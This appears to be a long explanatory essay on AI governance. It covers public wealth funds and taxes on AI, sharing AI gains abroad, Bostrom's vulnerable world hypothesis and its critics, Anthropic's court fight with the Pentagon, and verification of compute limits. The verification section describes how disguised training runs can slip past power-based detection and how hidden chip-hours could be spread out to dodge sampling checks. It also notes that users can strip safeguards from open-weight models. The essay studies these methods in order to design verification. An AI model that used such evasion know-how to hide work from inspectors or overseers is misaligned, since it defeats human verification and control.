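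The expert fund might achieve the most per dollar. The charity evaluator GiveWell has found that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good than handing out the same amount in cash. But a few unelected managers would have enormous influence. Under the proposal, they would come from different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefit their own. A trust would leave less to the managers' judgment. The Future of Life Institute has been researching one, called the Windfall Trust, in which everyone born on Earth would be entitled to a share.

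None of these designs would give the public control over the AI itself. O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge this and leave the question of control to others. They also accept that spending by elected governments would often be more legitimate, and would let an independent body replace the company's obligation with a fair, well-designed global tax.

### How a public wealth fund works

A public wealth fund owns investments on behalf of a country's citizens. Norway has put its oil income into one since the 1990s, and the fund is now worth around $2 trillion. The government tries to spend no more than about 3 percent of it a year, roughly its expected return after inflation, so that later generations benefit too.

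Alaska also pays its residents directly. Since 1976, its constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in a permanent fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property. The state now withdraws about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year. Part of this pays for public services, and the rest goes to eligible residents in equal dividends, which were $1,000 each in 2025. These payments aren't guaranteed. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court allowed it.

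Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported that OpenAI proposed a national Public Wealth Fund for AI in April 2026. The fund would give every American, including people who own no shares, a stake in the growth that AI brings. It could invest in AI developers and in the many other businesses that use AI, according to Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI as Trump explores* (2026). OpenAI did not say how the government and AI companies would pay for the fund. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company has offered to donate 1 to 5 percent of its shares.

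A public fund holding 5 percent of OpenAI would pay each American little. OpenAI was worth close to $800 billion in May, so the stake would be worth about $40 billion, or $118 for each American. If the fund paid out 5 percent a year, each person would get about $6. By comparison, Alaska's fund holds around $80 billion for 740,000 people, or more than $100,000 per resident.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go much further by making the top AI companies give half their stock to the government, according to Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary, in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*. Half of OpenAI at its May value and half of Anthropic at its November offering price would together be worth about $940 billion. With the same 5 percent withdrawal, each American would receive about $140 a year. To pay everyone $1,000 a year, the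 fund would need nearly $7 trillion.

A fund of AI shares could therefore replace a large part of people's wages only if the companies became many times more valuable. This may be acceptable, because people are most likely to need the money in that case. If AI falls short of expectations, the dividends will be small, but fewer people should have lost their jobs to it. Investing more widely, as OpenAI suggests, would make the fund safer but weaken it as insurance against job losses from AI.

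### When the government is a shareholder

President Trump said in June 2026 that "pieces" of AI companies could go to the American public, and that he would discuss a partnership with their executives. Dlouhy and colleagues report that Sam Altman had raised the idea of government stakes with the administration in early 2025. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks about handing over shares.

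In 2025 the US government took nearly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel by converting $11.1 billion of public funding into shares, without asking for seats on the board. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) reports that India may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support. A claim to shares in a company that has received public funding is better founded than a general demand for stock, because the public gets something back for money it put in.

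A government that owns shares in a company it regulates has a conflict of interest. If officials delayed an unsafe model for three months, they would also reduce the value of the public's investment. The conflict would be severe if the government owned half the shares of every leading developer, as Sanders proposes. Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund* explains that his fund would have some influence over how the companies are run. The fund could use that influence to press for caution, but it could just as easily press for higher dividends, or give a president a way to punish a company he disliked.

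Kalash prefers that the government hold small, non-voting stakes, with the returns going to a separate fund. This would reduce the danger of political interference, though the government would still profit from faster development. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want to offer shares as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

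### Taxes on profits, automation and compute

A tax doesn't require a company's consent, and it leaves the government with no shares to protect. The developer that earned $3 trillion would owe about $630 billion at the present US federal rate of 21 percent, before any deductions. That is well above the $371 billion it would owe under the Windfall Clause, but nearly all of it would go to one country. Like the clause, a profits tax collects nothing from a company that reinvests everything it earns.

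OpenAI's April paper also proposed a tax on companies that save a lot of money by replacing workers with automated systems, according to *OpenAI unveils new deal blueprint for superintelligence*. Such a tax would be hard to apply fairly. A bank that replaced 500 call centre workers would owe it, but a new bank that never hired any would owe nothing and could undercut the first.

Governments could also tax compute, which is easier to count than profit. A tax of 10 cents for each hour that an H100 chip runs would cost the owner of 100,000 of them about $88 million a year. It would reach companies that report no profit and make very large training runs more expensive, which might slow the race a little. But unless the law made exceptions, a hospital using AI to read scans would pay the same rate as a developer training a dangerous model. Companies could also build their data centres in countries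 without the tax. The US government has already tried taking a share of the revenue from some chip exports, which works much like a tax on foreign buyers of compute.

### Sharing with other countries

An American fund or tax would do nothing for a family in Ethiopia unless Congress chose to send some of the money abroad. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations' target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, has looked for more systematic ways to share the gains. Its *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining payments to poorer countries with technology and training, and with controls to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

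A report by Clare and colleagues, with a lead author from the same initiative, examines these options in more detail. Money is the most flexible, because a government that needs clean water more than chatbots can spend it on water. But corrupt officials can also steal it. Paying people directly would avoid that, but some governments would resent foreigners deciding who in their country gets the money.

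Subsidised compute would let local developers build models for their own languages and problems. A supplier could ship chips or, more cheaply, give out cloud computing credits, which developers would use to rent time on chips in someone else's data centre. Neither would help much without skilled people and reliable internet access. Only about one-fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still working there in 2022, and 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

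Cheaper access to finished models would help more people immediately. In early 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in the poorest countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix does, but customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price.

Some of this sharing may be unnecessary, since AI prices have fallen quickly and many good models are free to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists spreading benefits and power as one of the main advantages of open-weight models. But markets won't provide electricity or phones to people who can't pay for them, so basic infrastructure is probably the safest thing to fund first.

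### The security risks

The danger depends largely on whether the supplier can stop the sharing once something goes wrong:

| What a country receives | Whether the supplier can withdraw it | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Future payments only | The government spends it on weapons or its own AI race |
| Chips | No, unless they have remote controls | Smuggling, or secret training of dangerous models |
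| Cloud computing | Yes | Training of dangerous models, if the provider doesn't check |
| Use of a model on the supplier's servers | Yes | Harmful requests that get past the filters, and distillation |
| A downloadable model | No | Users remove the safeguards |

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that open-weight models can't be contained once released, because users can retrain them to get around the safeguards. Cloud computing and supervised access are much safer, though a supplier could threaten to cut them off to win an unrelated trade dispute. A long contract with penalties for doing so would help, if it still let the supplier block dangerous uses.

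Some AI tools are worth sharing even with a rival. The United States gives China data on satellite positions because a collision in orbit could harm both countries. Software that repairs security flaws might be worth sharing for the same reason.

### Whether the offers could buy restraint

*Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the United States could offer money or supervised access to its best models in return for commitments on safety and on stopping the spread of dangerous systems. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was a similar bargain.

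An offer to share the gains has to be worth more to a country than racing, and the country has to believe that the offer will be honoured. Suppose a government sees a 10 percent chance of building superintelligence first, values that at 100, and would have to spend 4 on the attempt. Racing is then worth 6. A share of the winner's gains worth 10 would persuade the government not to race if payment were certain. If it saw only an even chance of payment, the offer would be worth 5, and it would keep racing.

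China is therefore the hardest country to persuade. It has a real chance of catching up, has little reason to trust an American promise, and cares about security as well as income. Sharing technology with it could also make the race worse. Clare and colleagues point out that a country close behind the leader may try harder if the help narrows the gap, so sharing money or finished services would be safer than sharing chips or training methods.

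Most countries have almost no chance of building superintelligence first, so a modest offer could be worth more to them than trying to build it. Their cooperation would still be useful. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, for example, could refuse to host banned training runs and help stop chip smuggling. A treaty like MIRI's would need many countries to do this, and paying them in yearly instalments would give them a continuing reason to comply.

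## Security through surveillance: the vulnerable world hypothesis and its critics

Payments and treaties can restrain governments, but they don't stop one person who has a dangerous technology and wants to use it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the only general protection Bostrom finds against such people is to watch everyone all the time. He describes how this might work and what could go wrong, but doesn't recommend it.

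### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have avoided drawing one by luck rather than careful policy.

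Bostrom's main example is a different history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that anyone could get the same explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could close physics departments, but some students would work out why. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Extortionists, nihilists and people with grudges would then start destroying cities.

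According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade, or something equally bad. The default condition has three features:

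- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't reliably stop a person or small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** Countries have no dependable way to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

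He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to cause enormous damage | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
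| 2b | Many people each gain by doing a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody expects | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

AI could fit more than one type. A downloadable model that designed deadly pathogens for anyone who asked would be Type 1. Bostrom mentions the race to superintelligence as a possible Type 2a.

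Watching citizens would help mainly with Type 1 vulnerabilities. It would do little to stop two governments from racing each other. Bostrom adds that stronger control at home may have made wars worse, because the bloodiest ones depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

### Why he finds only two general remedies

The world could restrict technology, change people's motives, police them before they act, or govern itself globally. Bostrom rejects a complete stop to technology, which would mean ending inventive work almost everywhere and would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour selective limits. He would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making nuclear bombs easier to build. Such limits work only against dangers that people recognise in time.

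Changing motives would do little to reduce the Type 1 risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. Suppose the number required is equally likely to fall in each of four ranges, 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000, and that 10,000 people are willing. Halving them to 5,000 helps only if the weapon requires between 5,000 and 10,000 attackers. On a logarithmic scale, that interval covers about 30 percent of one of the four ranges, so the risk falls by about 7.5 percent.

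More specific measures also have gaps. Other scientists can rediscover a secret, common materials are hard to control, and punishment doesn't deter somebody who is willing to die. Preventive policing could stop an attacker whatever the weapon, if the police could recognise the preparations. Global governance could restrain states and also make each of them police its own territory, which matters if a pathogen released in one country would kill people in all of them.

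Bostrom's conclusion follows partly from his definitions. He defines the vulnerable condition as a lack of policing and governance, so more of both is bound to look like the solution. Whether they are the best solution depends on their dangers and on the alternatives.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may be impossible to deter. Even one in a million would be 8,200 people worldwide. If each of them could destroy a city, civilisation wouldn't last.

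To show what stopping them might take, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century prison design in which a guard could see into every cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI interprets the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed. The officer can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people supervise the officers. Wearers may take off the tag only in places monitored by other sensors, which include most buildings.

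Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 percent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. With today's population, that would be about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. AI makes it affordable. If people had to do all the watching, even one guard for every ten citizens would mean 820 million guards.

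False alarms could be a harder problem than money. If the system wrongly accused one innocent person in a thousand, it would accuse about 8.2 million innocent people to find 8,200 plotters, or a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Even then, the system could wrongly accuse no more than one person in 10,000.

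Bostrom also lists what could go wrong if the system worked perfectly. A despot could use it to prevent rebellion, and a majority could force its beliefs on everyone else. People who knew that every word was on record might become guarded and dull. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of dangers and benefits, which critics sometimes miss. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay against the idea, described the system as Bostrom's plan. When a reader objected in the exchange below the essay, its author admitted to some sloppy language. But Bostrom isn't neutral, since he says the hypothesis gives a considerable reason for surveillance and global governance.

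The argument about timing is the most troubling. A worldwide surveillance system would take years to build, while a blogger might explain how to make a newly discovered weapon in an afternoon. Governments might therefore want to build the system early and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to turn it on.

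### Tyranny that never ends

The economist Bryan Caplan examined this danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. In highlights on the economics website Econlib (2005), he says the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones didn't last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death.

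Caplan estimates, in what he admits is guesswork, a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more (Econlib, 2008). In the chapter, he lowers the figure to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country is left. He therefore warns that people who turn to world government for protection from catastrophe could bring about something worse.

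His reasoning applies to Bostrom's two remedies, world government and constant surveillance. Citizens of past dictatorships could compare their lives with those of people abroad, and reformers could wait for a leader to die. Under a world government, citizens would have no other country to compare with their own, and constant surveillance would expose the reformers while they waited. With both in place, a tyranny could last much longer than the Soviet Union did.

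Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one that a frightened government would rush through after an attack. This is plausible, since governments often expand their powers in emergencies, but it depends on the careful builders, or people like them, staying in charge. He also argues that some extra risk of tyranny might be worth accepting if surveillance prevented enough destruction.

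### Who watches the officers

Even without a dictator, the people running the system could be dangerous. With one officer for every thousand citizens, the world would need 8.2 million officers. At Bostrom's rate of one in a million, about eight of them would want to destroy civilisation, and they would know which places the cameras didn't cover. Many more would have ordinary reasons to abuse their access, such as wanting to blackmail someone or please a superior.

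Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on cameras that the police may switch on only with a warrant. Sanchez warns that officials might obey the rules for years, but the cameras would still be there when a panicked or malicious government took over.

Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" as a safeguard. Several independent groups would each have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. For example, a court, a parliamentary committee and a foreign inspector could each hold part of a cryptographic key. This would make casual abuse much harder, but it would give less protection against a government that could replace the judges or threaten the committee. Bostrom leaves open how likely such a design is to work.

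### A probability nobody knows

The case for surveillance depends on how likely a black ball is, and history is weak evidence of that. Suppose people have made 10,000 major inventions without drawing one. If each invention carried the same small risk, that risk could, by a standard statistical rule, be as high as 3 in 10,000. The chance of a black ball among the next 10,000 inventions could then be anything from zero to 95 percent. Besides, any surviving civilisation would have a clean record, however lucky it had been.

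Real inventions aren't random draws, and Bostrom accepts that scientists often have some idea of where the dangers lie. This helps his critics, because it makes narrower measures more useful. He suggests beginning with biology, where governments could check the backgrounds of laboratory staff and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Such measures wouldn't protect against an unexpected danger from another field, but they would cover one of the most likely dangers without putting a camera on everyone.

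### Building defences instead

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, would rather make attacks fail than monitor everyone who might attempt one. His 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism* calls for faster work on technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software. An air filter removes viruses no matter who released them, so nobody has to decide which citizens are suspicious. Buterin also thinks that strong defences support political freedom, citing mountainous Switzerland as an example.

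Bostrom partly agrees. His own principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, ideally so that the protection arrives first. But he doubts this is enough when destruction has a lasting advantage over protection. For instance, there may never be an affordable way to protect a city from a nuclear explosion.

How well defence works therefore depends on the weapon. It looks promising for software, because fixing a flaw in a widely used program stops every attacker from exploiting it on computers that have installed the update. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model for this kind of work. Defences against pathogens are slower and more expensive to build. For AI itself, governments could also monitor chips, which is much less intrusive than monitoring people.

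Weapons that nobody has thought of are a problem for both surveillance and defence. Nobody can prepare a specific defence against such a weapon, which seems to favour surveillance, but the freedom officers would need to know what building one looks like in order to stop it.

### How the answer depends on the chance of tyranny

An expected-loss comparison multiplies the harm of each outcome by its probability. The following numbers are invented. Count the devastation of civilisation as a loss of 100, and suppose it has a 10 percent chance of happening this century. Surveillance would cut that chance to 2 percent, at a cost of 1 in money and lost privacy. A permanent tyranny would also be a loss of 100. Its chance is 1 percent without surveillance and t with it. The expected losses are

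10% × 100 + 1% × 100 = 11 without surveillance, and

2% × 100 + t × 100 + 1 = 3 + 100t with it.

Surveillance is better only if t is below 8 percent. The limit changes a great deal with how bad tyranny is and how likely devastation was to begin with. The last column assumes that surveillance again removes four-fifths of the danger:

| Loss from permanent tyranny | Highest acceptable chance of tyranny if devastation has a 10% chance | The same if devastation has a 3% chance |
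|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 8% | 2.4% |
| 300 | 3.3% | 1.5% |

If surveillance raised the chance of tyranny to 5 percent, it would be worthwhile in only two of these six cases. Caplan's estimate of 25 percent for a world with a single country is above every limit in the table, though it covers a thousand years instead of a century.

Surveillance faces an even stricter test when defensive technology is an alternative. Suppose defensive technology only halved the 10 percent risk of devastation, also cost 1, and left the chance of tyranny at 1 percent. If devastation and tyranny each count as a loss of 100, its expected loss would be 7. Surveillance would then be the better choice only if it kept the chance of tyranny below 4 percent, even though it prevents more destruction.

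### Anthropic's two limits

If AI does most of the surveillance, the companies that supply it might be able to refuse to take part. Anthropic tried to limit what the US military could do with its models, and the dispute reached the courts in March 2026.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed it to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

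Anthropic said that Claude wasn't reliable enough to wage autonomous war, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon's main argument was that a private company shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. No commander would want to depend on such a call in the middle of a battle. The Pentagon also said that the two limits were unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according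 to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But that statement doesn't bind the next defence secretary, as a contract might.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he might declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

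### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

| | California court, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Reason for the Pentagon's action | Retaliation for criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
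| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but held that the law before her covers hidden sabotage, not an open disagreement about a contract. Once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic can't see what users ask it, change it or switch it off. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael called the company hostile. Two days after the date on the memo, he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract.

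The appeals court in Washington considered a broader law. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that its definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions and had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in California. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that they held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude would "fail to engage" when needed.

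The judges also gave different weight to similar facts. Lin emphasised that Anthropic couldn't enforce its terms after delivering a model. The majority in Washington worried that it could train restrictions into a model before delivery. The Pentagon tests each new version, but a test could miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. That risk is a good reason to be cautious with any AI supplier, but a weak reason to single out Anthropic. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

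Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought Congress had wanted to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that under the ruling a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

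On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

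Two days later, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His list is broader than the two limits Lin found Anthropic had insisted on keeping.

### Who can limit a government's use of AI

The September ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Contractors may still use Claude for other customers, and other federal agencies may still use it. Anthropic doesn't have to remove its limits. A company can therefore refuse to take part in surveillance, but it can't stop the government from finding another supplier. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

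This is another race dynamic, in which a careful supplier loses business to one that sets fewer conditions. The designation adds to the pressure. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures together could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and a smaller company might have given in. An open-weight model offers even less protection, because its maker can't refuse anyone.

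Anthropic's contract terms were a weak version of the independent consent that Bostrom's safeguard requires. There is a good democratic argument for the Pentagon's view that no company should have such a power, since voters didn't choose Amodei and can't remove him. But if companies can't set the limits, Congress and the courts have to set them, and a standard of "all lawful uses" protects citizens only as well as the law does.

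Neither court decided which kinds of AI surveillance are lawful. They also didn't decide whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to make a company supply a model without restrictions, because Hegseth never carried out that threat. Congress could answer both questions. A law against using AI to build profiles of citizens from data already on sale would apply to the Pentagon whichever company's model it used.

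## Monitoring chips instead of people

Enforcing a limit on superintelligence might take far less surveillance than Bostrom's panopticon. Training a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips, so governments could monitor the chips without monitoring most people. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that countries could probably verify compliance with many such agreements even if they needed to start very soon. Most of the verification technology needs years of development, but they think inspectors with enough access could often compensate for its absence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds verification similarly promising for data centres, but much less so for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons.

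The methods run roughly from the least intrusive to the most:

| Method | What it reveals | Readiness in late 2026 | Whose privacy it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from the factory | How many exist and who bought them | Possible now | Chipmakers and their customers |
| Locating data centres | Where the large ones are | Works for large sites | Few people, unless the search extends to small buildings |
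| Inspectors on site | Whether the declared chips are there | Possible now, with permission | Owners and their staff |
| Features built into chips | Rough location, and perhaps the type of work | Location checks in use; the rest in development | Chip owners |
| Checks on what chips did | Whether a large training run took place | Experiments and designs | Developers and their users |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Plans, hidden sites, false records | Possible now | Employees and their colleagues |
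| Intelligence gathering | Potentially anything | In use | Anyone an agency targets |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* instead sorts methods by how much access the suspected country must grant, which gives a different order. Satellites and phone taps need no permission, but images of buildings and recordings of conversations don't directly show what the chips inside are computing.

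### Finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to follow from the factory through testing and packaging to a data centre, but chips already sold are harder to trace. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably identify many of the remaining owners, but about a million chips might still be unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because a developer can spread one training run over many sites.

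Satellites can find the largest sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

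How well satellites could enforce a compute limit depends on how high the limit is. By MIRI's figures, a container of 100 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft treaty's ban begins, in 117 days, so satellites alone could not enforce the ban. The same container would need about 320 years to reach MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, and 10,000 H100s would need more than three years.

Inspectors could start immediately, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave, but getting countries to admit them is difficult. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, since inspectors could also spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the type that required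 inspections. A chip inspector might likewise learn how a rival arranges its chips or who its customers are.

Some chips can report roughly where they are. A server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip answers with a message signed by its own secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Beijing would take at least about 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. This check reveals little about the chip's owner, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

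A more ambitious design adds a secure processor to each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could record samples of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Some proposals also include remote off-switches, which would be more dangerous if misused because whoever controlled them could also stop a hospital's computers.

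### Telling training from ordinary use

Training an AI model repeats the same cycle of calculations, so its power use follows a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect this pattern even when a company claims only to be serving customers. The method caught most disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise the researchers tried still went undetected about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93 percent more computation to train an equally good model.

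This is encouraging, since Scher and Thiergart had expected it to be difficult to catch a determined state with power readings. But the evidence still comes from research settings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), for example, relies on measurements from one Nvidia H200 chip. Power metering is also one of the less intrusive checks, because a meter can't read a customer's messages.

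Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text to customers but not the much larger amounts of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the company's code.

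### A private check, step by step

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A company with 1,000 H100s reports that, in a 30-day month, it spent just under six days on a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP and the rest serving customers. The check below combines the accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe with a device that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

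1. **Count the hours.** Inspectors count the chips and make sure that all data entering or leaving passes through monitored cables. The chips have 720,000 hours of work to account for.
2. **Declare the work.** The company reports about 140,000 chip-hours of training and 580,000 of serving customers.
3. **Record fingerprints.** A device on the cables turns all the data into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data but don't reveal what it says. Inspectors receive only the hashes. The company can watch everything the device sends them. It also gives them hashes of the half-trained model, saved at regular intervals.
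4. **Pick samples.** Inspectors choose some records at random after the work is finished. The company sends the original data and the model to a separate, secure data centre that both sides trust. If it has changed anything, the hashes won't match.
5. **Repeat the work.** The secure data centre answers the sampled customer requests again. For training, it starts from one saved version of the model and checks that the declared calculations produce the next. The inspectors learn only whether the results match.
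6. **Add up what is left.** To reach the limit, the company would have had to hide another 140,000 chip-hours of training, or 24 percent of the time it reported as customer service.

If each sample covers an equal amount of reported time and the secure centre recognises every false record, the chance that 20 random checks find at least one is

1 − 0.76²⁰ ≈ 99.6 percent.

A cheater could spread the hidden work over a year so that it made up only about 1.6 percent of the records. Inspectors would then need about 200 checks for a 96 percent chance of finding it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 checks would give the same chance, however much data the company handled.

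The device is still a design, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would mainly stop a company from getting the results of secret training out of the building. The trusted data centre is a bigger obstacle, because rivals would have to agree on every machine in it. AI calculations also don't always repeat exactly, so inspectors would have to tolerate small differences that a cheat might exploit. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes instead that a protected program beside the training system produce a record that outsiders can check with little effort.

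The check would put customers' privacy at risk, because it works only if the company keeps their messages for as long as the agreement requires. The inspectors wouldn't read them, but thieves could steal them and a later government could demand them. A short storage period would reduce this danger but would give inspectors less time to choose their samples.

A mathematical proof could replace some of the repeated work. In November 2026, Anthropic and its partners released FlashProve, which proves that a particular model wrote a particular reply without revealing the model's parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the extra cost at about 72 times that of ordinary use. Proving every reply would be far too expensive, but proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1 percent to the cost of ordinary use. FlashProve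 doesn't cover training.

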